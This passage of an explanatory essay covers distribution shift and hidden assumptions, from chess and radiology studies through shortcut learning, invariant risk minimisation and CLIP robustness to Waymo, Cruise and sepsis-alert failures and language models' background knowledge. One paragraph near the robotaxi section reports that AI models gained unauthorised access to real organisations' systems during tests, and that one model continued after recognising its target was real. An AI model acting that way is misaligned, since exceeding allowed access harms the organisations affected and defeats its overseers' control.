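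Experts are susceptible too. In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one, and asked for the shortest win. Many players found only the familiar sequence. Its presence reduced the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. When a small change to the position made the familiar sequence impossible, the experts were much better at finding the short one.

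In a related experiment, players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar one. They evidently couldn't tell how narrow their search was. The effect was weaker in stronger players, so the result doesn't show that expertise makes people rigid.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to explain why they had reached such different conclusions, and found that they largely agreed. An expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Experienced nurses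 can often recognise a sick baby before tests confirm an infection. Long-range political forecasters and stock pickers have much less to learn from because their environments are too unpredictable.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. Each new case would have increased his confidence. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, since people can feel equally sure when the two conditions don't hold.

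Their paper is a review and a joint position statement, so it has no single experiment to replicate. Its conditions are sensible but hard to apply to a new case. An expert who knows that their environment used to be regular may not know whether it still is.

### Carrying on and stopping

Human judgement is also brittle outside its usual conditions, at least in some tasks. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths. They had added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth to the last case, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report seeing it. The result shows how much a skilled observer can fail to notice while doing a familiar job. The severity of the failure varies from task to task. Chess masters still do slightly better than weak players on random positions, whereas Luchins's practised subjects did far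 worse than people with no practice.

When people notice that something is wrong, they often look for the reason. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-old infants a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall or hover without support. The infants then preferred exploring that toy to playing with a new one. Those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it on a surface, and those who had seen it hover tended to drop it, as if they were testing the property that had surprised them. Jasmin Perez and Feigenson reported in 2022 that infants lost this interest once they had seen an explanation for the event, such as a gap in the wall.

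Adults may also act before they have an explanation. Klein interviewed a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. This is one man's recollection, and officers who left a building for no good reason are less likely to tell the story. But he seems to have ordered the crew out because the fire didn't match his expectations, without knowing which of his assumptions had failed.

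## What does a trained model take for granted?

A trained model takes for granted that the cases it is used on will resemble its training data. This assumption comes from the way people train and test models, not from anything they deliberately write into them. It extends to regularities that nobody noticed, such as most photographs of cows also showing grass. Researchers have tried to make models less dependent on such regularities by using methods based on causation and broader training data. Broader data seem to have helped more, but some image models tested in 2026 still do badly when two familiar regularities fail at once.

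### The same-source assumption

To train an image classifier, engineers collect n labelled examples. Each consists of an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as "cow". A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance 0 if the model f gives the right label and 1 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss on the sample as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

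Engineers ordinarily train a model by empirical risk minimisation, which means minimising its average loss on a sample of past cases, but they want a low average loss on future cases. The sample is a good guide to future cases if every example, past or future, is an independent draw from the same probability distribution P(X, Y).

The usual test doesn't check the assumption that a model will be used on data from the same source as its training data. Engineers shuffle their data and set some aside as a test set, which guarantees that the training and test data share a source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) repeats the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani's description of this assumption as "the big lie in machine learning" and uses MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, as an example. The original images came from different writers under different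 conditions, and the compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets contained similar mixtures. The paper points out that data don't come shuffled in nature, and that although shuffling made the test fair, it discarded information about how digits vary from one group of writers to another.

The assumption resembles the law of inertia, but it makes no allowance for known exceptions. An ordinary classifier uses the same calculation for a cow on a beach and a cow in a field, unless someone adds a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

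### Three kinds of shift

The distribution P(X, Y) can be split in two ways, as P(X) · P(Y|X) or as P(Y) · P(X|Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given the input. Researchers name the kinds of distribution shift after the part that changes:

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The model meets a different mixture of inputs, but each input still deserves the same label. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs starts to receive photographs taken at dusk.
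- **Label shift:** P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Some labels become more common, but the cases with each label look as they did before. For example, more patients have flu in winter, with the usual symptoms.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes. The same input now calls for a different label. For example, doctors adopt a stricter definition of high blood pressure, and a reading that used to count as normal no longer does.

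These kinds of shift can overlap. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a cough, and 10% of other patients do. If one patient in ten has flu, the probability that a patient with a cough has flu is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If half of all patients have flu, the probability rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. The cough rates in the two groups haven't changed, so this is label shift, but P(Y|X) has also changed. A model that learned the first figure will underestimate the probability that a coughing patient has flu during an epidemic.

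### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. To illustrate with numbers, suppose the training set has equal numbers of each animal, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of the pictures right. One that looks only at the animal's shape gets 90% right, because it misclassifies some unusual poses. Training favours the background classifier because its average loss is lower, at 0.05 rather than 0.10. It will also tend to score higher on a test set from the same source, so it will seem to be the better choice.

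If 95% of the cows instead stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the background classifier scores 5%, while the shape classifier still scores 90%. The background classifier does worse than the shape classifier whenever fewer than 90% of the animals are in their usual surroundings.

Using both cues may not help. Suppose that each cue indicates either "cow" or "camel", and that their errors are independent. In the training data, the background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of pictures, while the shape is right and the background wrong in 4.5%. The best rule is therefore to follow the background whenever the two disagree, which gives the same answers as ignoring shape. More pictures from the same source would not change this.

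Whether this is covariate shift or concept shift depends on which features the classifier uses. Anyone who sees the whole picture will label each animal as before, so for them this is covariate shift, in which cows on sand used to be rare and are now common. For a classifier that uses only the background, it is concept shift, because a grassy picture used to show a cow 95% of the time and now does so 5% of the time. Fodor similarly thought the law of inertia was plausible only for some choices of fluents.

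### Shortcuts

The background classifier uses a shortcut, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The article brought together many failures of the image classifiers of the 2010s. These networks failed to recognise cows on beaches, and one might label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". They classified a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant.

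Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but could only guess when the positions changed, because it had learned to use position. It could instead have used shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended answer. A convolutional network could not have relied on position in this way. It applies the same filters across the whole image, so the assumption that position doesn't matter is built into its design.

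A shortcut is therefore a mistake only relative to a purpose. The grass rule would work for someone sorting holiday photographs by landscape. Geirhos and colleagues add that people use machine learning for complex problems because they mostly can't state the intended rule formally. This is the qualification problem again. Engineers who can't list what makes something a cow supply examples instead, and the examples contain regularities they didn't intend.

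Later work found that methods for reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut could increase its reliance on another. In 2023, Zhiheng Li and colleagues showed this with UrbanCars, a set of artificial pictures they built with two shortcuts in each. Language models also have shortcuts, some of which affect their practical advice.

### Models that tie on the test

In the cow example, the training data favour the wrong rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which the training data don't favour any one rule. If the shape classifier had also scored 95%, neither training nor testing could have distinguished it from the background classifier, and the choice between them would have depended on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that training starts from. D'Amour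 and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on data from the training source.

To find out how much this matters, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random numbers. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the copies averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the normal photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

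They did the same with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies performed similarly on the standard test set but varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. There were only 287 such images, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Copies of a language model called BERT were also about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, but some copies associated occupations with men or women much more strongly than others.

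These experiments are also several years old, but they show that two models can have the same design, training data and test score and still rely on different conditions. An engineer therefore can't work out what a model takes for granted just by inspecting the data.

Larger comparisons have since found that a model's accuracy before a shift often predicts its accuracy afterwards. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and measured their accuracy before and after various shifts. The models usually did worse after a shift, but when the researchers plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale, the points often fell close to a straight line. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.996) for 219 ImageNet models tested on a new set of photographs collected in the same way.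 For 162 models tested on satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984.

The two results are compatible because Miller and colleagues compared models of very different accuracy, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with nearly the same accuracy. Similarly, height predicts weight well in a population that includes children, but not among adults who are all 170 centimetres tall.

Some shifts also break the pattern. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in images of breast tissue. Models that scored 95% on images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. *Accuracy on the Line* therefore gives engineers a useful rule of thumb, but they need a way to check that it holds for a new shift before relying on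 it. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) suggests measuring how often models agree with each other, because that rate tends to follow a line only when their accuracy does.

### Learning what stays the same

A causal link between two things should survive changes that break a mere association. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, invariant risk minimisation, which keeps data from different sources, or "environments", separate instead of shuffling them together. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. The model should discard the link between cows and grass, because it varies, and keep the link between cows and their shape, which is the same in both countries.

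They illustrate the principle with three variables, where X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂. For instance, rainfall (X₁) might affect the level of a river (Y), which affects the reading on a gauge (X₂). The task is to predict the level from the other two. Rainfall and the river's response to it are more variable in some environments than in others, with a variance of 10 in one and 20 in another. The best prediction from both variables gives them these weights:

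| Environment | Weight on rainfall | Weight on gauge | Weight if rainfall is used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Variance 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

A model trained in the ordinary way would rely almost entirely on the gauge, which is sensible while the gauge works. If the gauge jams at a reading of a million, the model's prediction becomes absurd. A prediction from rainfall alone is less accurate in normal conditions, but the jammed gauge doesn't affect it, and the weight on rainfall is the same in both environments.

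In general, the method looks for a representation Φ of the input for which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment. For common loss functions, this means that the expected value of Y given Φ(X) is the same everywhere. A representation that records only the background fails this condition, because grass indicates a cow with a different probability in each country. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues train the model f to minimise:

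Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · f) at w = 1)² ]

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ. It is large if scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, which shows that the model is not the best one for that environment.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested its method on handwritten digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were changed at random, so a rule based on shape could score only about 75%. The digits were also coloured red or green, and colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training produced a model that scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. The paper's method scored 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below a model given the digits without colour.

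### Why the gains were disputed

A year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four inventors of invariant risk minimisation, cast doubt on its practical value. In their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built a test, DomainBed, to compare ordinary training with eight methods designed to cope with new conditions. They trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, each time leaving out one kind of image, such as cartoons, and testing the network on it. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for invariant risk minimisation and 67.2% for the best method.

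Even on the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training, scoring 51.8% against 52.0% averaged over the held-out environments. It did clearly better, 70.2% against 58.5%, only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used data from the test environment to help choose each method's settings, such as λ. Someone who doesn't know which assumption will fail has no such data. The two researchers concluded that every method, including ordinary training, rests on an untestable assumption about what will stay the same, and that "only time can tell if we have made a good choice".

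Later work mostly supports their doubts. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case in which the method prefers an invariant model that does worse on new data. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) argue that the balance between a model's complexity and its fit to the training data is what matters, and they recommend ordinary training with limits on complexity. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties may raise the training error so much that they hurt performance everywhere, and proposes applying them only where they don't worsen the fit.

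*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a result in favour of causal methods. When the colours of the digits were the reverse of those in training, its method scored 59.9%, against 21.1% for ordinary training and 21.5% for invariant risk minimisation. This suggests that the causal idea can work, but the task was artificial and had only one misleading feature, which the experimenters had added.

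Collecting several environments may not even be necessary. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that a single set of pictures is enough to reject grass, because if grass appears with only 80% of the cows, it can't be what makes them cows. But the paper grants that such a strict standard might also reject a cow's real features if some pictures have the wrong label. In the numerical example above, the shape classifier makes more mistakes in training than the background classifier, so counting exceptions would count against shape first.

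More basically, a method of this kind can reject only the links that vary in its data. If every cow in every training environment wore a yellow ear tag, the tag would look as invariant as the horns. Someone therefore has to collect data in which the misleading link is weaker in some environments than in others. Reiter's axioms had a similar weakness, since they worked only if the designer had thought of every cause of change.

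### Broader data

Suppose photographers add pictures from beaches, zoos and snowfields to the cow and camel data until only 70% of the animals are in their usual surroundings. The background classifier now scores 70% and the shape classifier still scores 90%, so ordinary training favours shape without any causal method. Broader data can therefore remove a shortcut if they include enough cases where it fails.

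The best-known evidence that this works in practice came from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a comparison between CLIP and a conventional network that was equally accurate on ImageNet. As the test pictures became less like ImageNet, the conventional network got much worse, while CLIP remained fairly accurate. Researchers call this effective robustness, meaning that a model does better after a shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. The book cautions that OpenAI did not release the training data, so outsiders couldn't check how many of the test pictures CLIP had already seen.

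CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, including the size of its training set, the captions and the loss function. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) varied these separately and found that none of the three explained CLIP's gain in robustness, whereas changing the source of the images made a large difference. A follow-up, *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), compared individual sources and found that mixing them could dilute the robustness that the best one gave. However, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question, and noted that the experiments crediting the data had used models with low accuracy.

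If the data are responsible, one possible reason is that training on varied pictures teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features in general. Another is that the web already contains pictures like those in the test, so the test involves little shift. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an experiment in which Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on web pictures from which they had removed drawings and other artistic images. They found that much of CLIP's usual success with such images depended on having seen similar ones in training. Which reason is right matters mainly when the model is used in conditions that its training data do not cover.

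### Do larger models take less for granted?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) reports three tests of 194 CLIP-type models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. ImageNet measures ordinary accuracy. In CelebA, the model classifies whether a celebrity has blonde hair, and there is one shortcut, gender, because the blonde celebrities are mostly women. In UrbanCars, the model classifies a car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup, and there are two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

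The tests on CelebA and UrbanCars divided the pictures into groups, such as pickups on a city street beside a traffic light, and reported results for the group with the lowest accuracy. An average can hide failures in a small group. In the cow and camel example, the background classifier scores 95% overall but gets every cow on sand wrong.

The table gives the correlation between performance on each test and the size of the model or its training set. A value of 1 means that larger models or training sets always did better, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

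| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition, but size barely predicted how well they handled two shortcuts at once. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst groups in UrbanCars. The correlation between size and performance was 0.52 when both shortcuts pointed to the right answer, but only 0.16 when both pointed to the wrong one. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is typical.

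The researchers also compared models that differed only in size, and the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average. But scores improved in 12 comparisons and declined in 13, and some changes were large. In one family, the score fell from 82% to 34% and then rose to 50% as the models grew. This is good evidence that size does not reliably help, but only weak evidence that it hurts. The near-zero correlation also depends somewhat on the labels' wording, since it rose to 0.19 with a different set of phrases.

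Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on the choice of data. Models trained on one carefully selected collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, and they attribute the whole gap to the selection. That seems too strong, because the models also differed in design. Models trained on another unfiltered collection and on a filtered version of it had the same average (62.0%). Comparisons between models of the same design tend to favour selected and larger collections, so selection probably helps, but it is hard to say how much.

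Their results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that the size of the training set did not explain CLIP's robustness. Larger web collections are often more varied too, and a correlation can't separate the effects of size and variety. Both findings suggest that the data matters more than the size of the model.

These models are much smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots, and the UrbanCars pictures are artificial. The evidence on larger systems that combine images and language is similar but less specific. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests current models on distorted images, likewise finds that robustness "is not a function of parameter count". *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that models with strong results on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images or unusual viewpoints. It also notes that when tests change a detail,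 such as an object's colour, so that the correct answer changes, the model's answer often stays the same. Dennett's sandwich-maker would have failed in the same way by carrying on after hearing that the turkey was poisoned.

Many of these tests change only how a picture looks, such as by adding blur or noise. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) points out that they mainly test perception. It adds meaningful but misleading content to see whether this disrupts the reasoning of models that work through a problem before answering. A model that can recognise a blurred cow might still rely on the grass, so good results on distorted images do not show that it has stopped using shortcuts.

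## Which assumptions have failed in deployed systems?

Some of the assumptions that have failed in deployed systems were built into a trained model, and others were built into the rules and staffing around it. Two robotaxi companies in San Francisco each had procedures for trouble on the road that relied on assumptions that turned out to be false. Hospitals faced a more familiar kind of distribution shift in 2020, when COVID-19 changed the patient population that a sepsis model was scoring.

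### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo soon stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Self-driving cars are generally programmed to stop if they are unsure (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo had foreseen that traffic lights might fail, and designed its cars to treat failed lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm its choice before it moves. Waymo introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

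Waymo seems to have assumed that requests would arrive slowly enough for its staff to keep up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute. Hardly any car waits if five arrive each minute, but if 20 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, a new request has 300 ahead of it and will wait 30 minutes. Each car still behaves just as it would in a smaller outage.

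Each car could detect that the traffic light in front of it was out, but the cars lacked information about the extent of the outage. Waymo's main fix was to give them that information, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

During the San Francisco power cut, people had to step in. Mass Transit (2026) reports that Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. That seems right, because remote staff were the safeguard for situations the software couldn't handle alone,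 and the power cut created more of these than they could handle.

Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that the cars also stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand. These figures can't be combined into a failure rate, because one car could stop several times and some stops may not have been at dark signals.

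The repair was specific to power cuts, and knowing about them would not have helped with two later failures. In July 2026, cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because several cars couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

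### The car that pulled over

In October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that how its cars responded to a collision depended on what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases they pulled over out of traffic, and in others they stayed where they were. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why this car had responded wrongly, and published a redacted version of the firm's report (Cruise, 2024).

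The software worked out the point of impact from the last position it had for the object. Just before the collision, the pedestrian was so low and so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

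The designers had assumed that an injured person would be at their last tracked position and that the map would be correct. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so apart from the map, the car seems to have worked as they intended.

It also had several signals that something was wrong. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Then a wheel began to spin because her body resisted the car's movement. After about six seconds, the mismatch between the wheels triggered a mode meant for mechanical trouble, and the car stopped. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

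In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024), an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, draws lessons from the published reports. He writes that the car acted as if it were "forgetting" a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. A person would assume that she was still nearby, by something like the law of inertia. Exponent's explanation is slightly different. It attributes what the car did after the collision to losing her position, not to losing the label "pedestrian", because the software treated any unidentified object as a possible person.

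The two also disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that it might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman cites the firm's own calculations to argue that the car could have stopped in time by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, about 0.8 seconds before the impact. But they agree about the dragging: an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without looking.

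Cruise fixed the fault with a software update for 950 vehicles, and said the update would have kept the car where it was. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by then, so by that estimate the chance of even one such collision was about 5% to 40%. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the problem in advance.

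### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment improves the chances of survival. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic, a maker of medical records software, to alert staff to patients who may have it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused these alerts because nurses reported too many.

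To see whether the nurses were right, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

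The nurses were right about the numbers, but this doesn't show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, or about 14%. Emptier hospitals could therefore explain only part of the rise from 9% to 21%, and could not explain the increase in total alerts. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or from changes in the patients' condition. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 made many people dangerously ill, but Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy.

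The usual explanation is that one of the model's assumptions had failed. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the false alarms to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, a feverish patient on a ward often had a bacterial infection, but during the first wave many had a virus. This is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the model's accuracy.

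Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert on the assumption that the infection was bacterial. Even a correct alert about a patient with COVID-19 might therefore have prompted the wrong treatment, and retraining the model would not have fixed this.

The model had no warning for a change in its patients, but the change was visible in the number of alerts. That number had barely moved one week after the first case, but by the third week it had risen by almost half. The nurses noticed at about that time, and the hospital could simply switch the alerts off, which would be harder to do with a system driving a car in traffic.

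Epic made a longer-term repair to its sepsis model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the original model as having fixed weights, whereas the version released in November 2022 trains on each hospital's own records. This removes the assumption that all hospitals are alike, but the model still depends on a hospital's future patients resembling its past ones.

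Results have also varied after local training. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, but it still produced many false alarms.

### The operational design domain

Engineers try to write down the assumptions a self-driving car depends on in its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to run. These can include places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A company might limit its cars to mapped streets in one city, at up to 35 miles an hour, in nothing worse than light rain.

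Limits on the conditions in which a car may drive are useful because nobody has to prove that it can handle snow if it never drives in snow. Companies can add limits after a failure, and cities can add their own. According to GSMinfo, the San Francisco mayor's office now thinks that robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but not in unusual ones, and uses virtual fences to keep them away from large events.

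A car depends on much that a description of the road and the weather leaves out. Waymo's cars had a rule for dark signals, so the designers had considered power cuts. But the cars also depended on the company having enough staff free to answer questions, and that condition failed.

Some conditions are also beyond a company's control. It can keep its cars off flooded streets, but it can't prevent other drivers from hitting pedestrians. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car should have been able to track the pedestrian through the crash. He argues that developers' sense of what is reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. This is sensible, but the qualification problem suggests that even a methodical list of conditions will leave something out.

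A car may already be carrying passengers when a condition fails, so it also needs a fallback. The industry calls the goal of this fallback a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, this only means the car has come to a stable stop, and other options may be safer.

The fallback has background assumptions too. Stopping is safe only if the car isn't in anyone's way, but one of Waymo's stationary cars was blocking a fire engine. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars so quick to pull over because people criticised earlier ones for stopping and blocking traffic. If so, an attempt to remove one bad assumption introduced another. He recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling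 over. His rule would probably have prevented the dragging, although, like Waymo's cars in the power cut, it relies on staff being available.

A written condition can also be false. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests whose instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. According to Anthropic, the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of a simulation, though one model continued after recognising that its target was real.

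### The successes nobody reports

These cases show how assumptions fail, but not how often. The news covers a car that blocks a fire engine, but not one that crosses a dark intersection without trouble. Waymo's count of 7,000 crossings is a rare exception, which the company published while defending itself against criticism. Waymo did not give the number of requests for help, so its account doesn't show how many crossings the cars managed on their own.

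Failures can also go unreported. According to Koopman, Cruise's first mandatory report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging, and the video the company showed journalists ended at the moment of impact. A commentary from CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, urged Waymo to disclose much more about its own incidents, which included hitting pets and failing to stop for school buses.

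The sepsis study is less exposed to this bias because it counted alerts at 24 hospitals, not just where nurses had complained. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals but followed a mixed pattern at the smaller ones, which data from Michigan alone would not have shown.

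## Do language models use background knowledge that nobody states?

Language models use a lot of unstated background knowledge, but not reliably. The best models of 2026 do as well as people on a test that points to the missing information. They do less well when they have to notice for themselves that an unstated fact matters, and they often rely on unstated facts that no longer apply. Much of the evidence comes from questions that look trivial, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

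### Understanding what a sentence leaves out

"He left the bank at the age of sixty" implies that the man worked at the bank, although the sentence doesn't mention a job. "He left the bank after talking with a friend" implies only that he walked out. Linguists who study frame semantics explain the difference by saying that the same verb can evoke different "frames", or bodies of background knowledge about a kind of situation. (These have nothing to do with the coordinate frames that gave the frame problem its name.)

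*FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests models on pairs like this. The model gets two sentences with the same verb and a question, such as which sentences describe Noah quitting his job. It can answer with the first, the second, both or neither, so guessing would score about 25%. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% and GPT-5 scored 99.1%, while three human annotators averaged 96.3%. Two much smaller models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, both scored 98.6%. In Japanese, the best model scored 99.1% and the annotators 94.9%. Very small models did much worse, and the smallest never got half the English items right.

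The human score isn't independent of how the items were selected, because Yano and Sasano kept only items that at least two of the three annotators had answered correctly, then calculated the score from the same answers. This probably makes the human score too high, which strengthens the result for the models. A bigger worry is that GPT-5 wrote the sentences. To check whether this mattered, Yano and Sasano had Gemini 3.1 Pro write another 100 items, and the results were similar.

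Some of the remaining errors are debatable. The largest Qwen and Gemma models answered that the speaker gets hurt in both "I grazed my knee on the wall" and "I grazed the wall with my knee". That answer counts as correct only for the first sentence, but in both the speaker is rounding a corner too fast and could easily get hurt.

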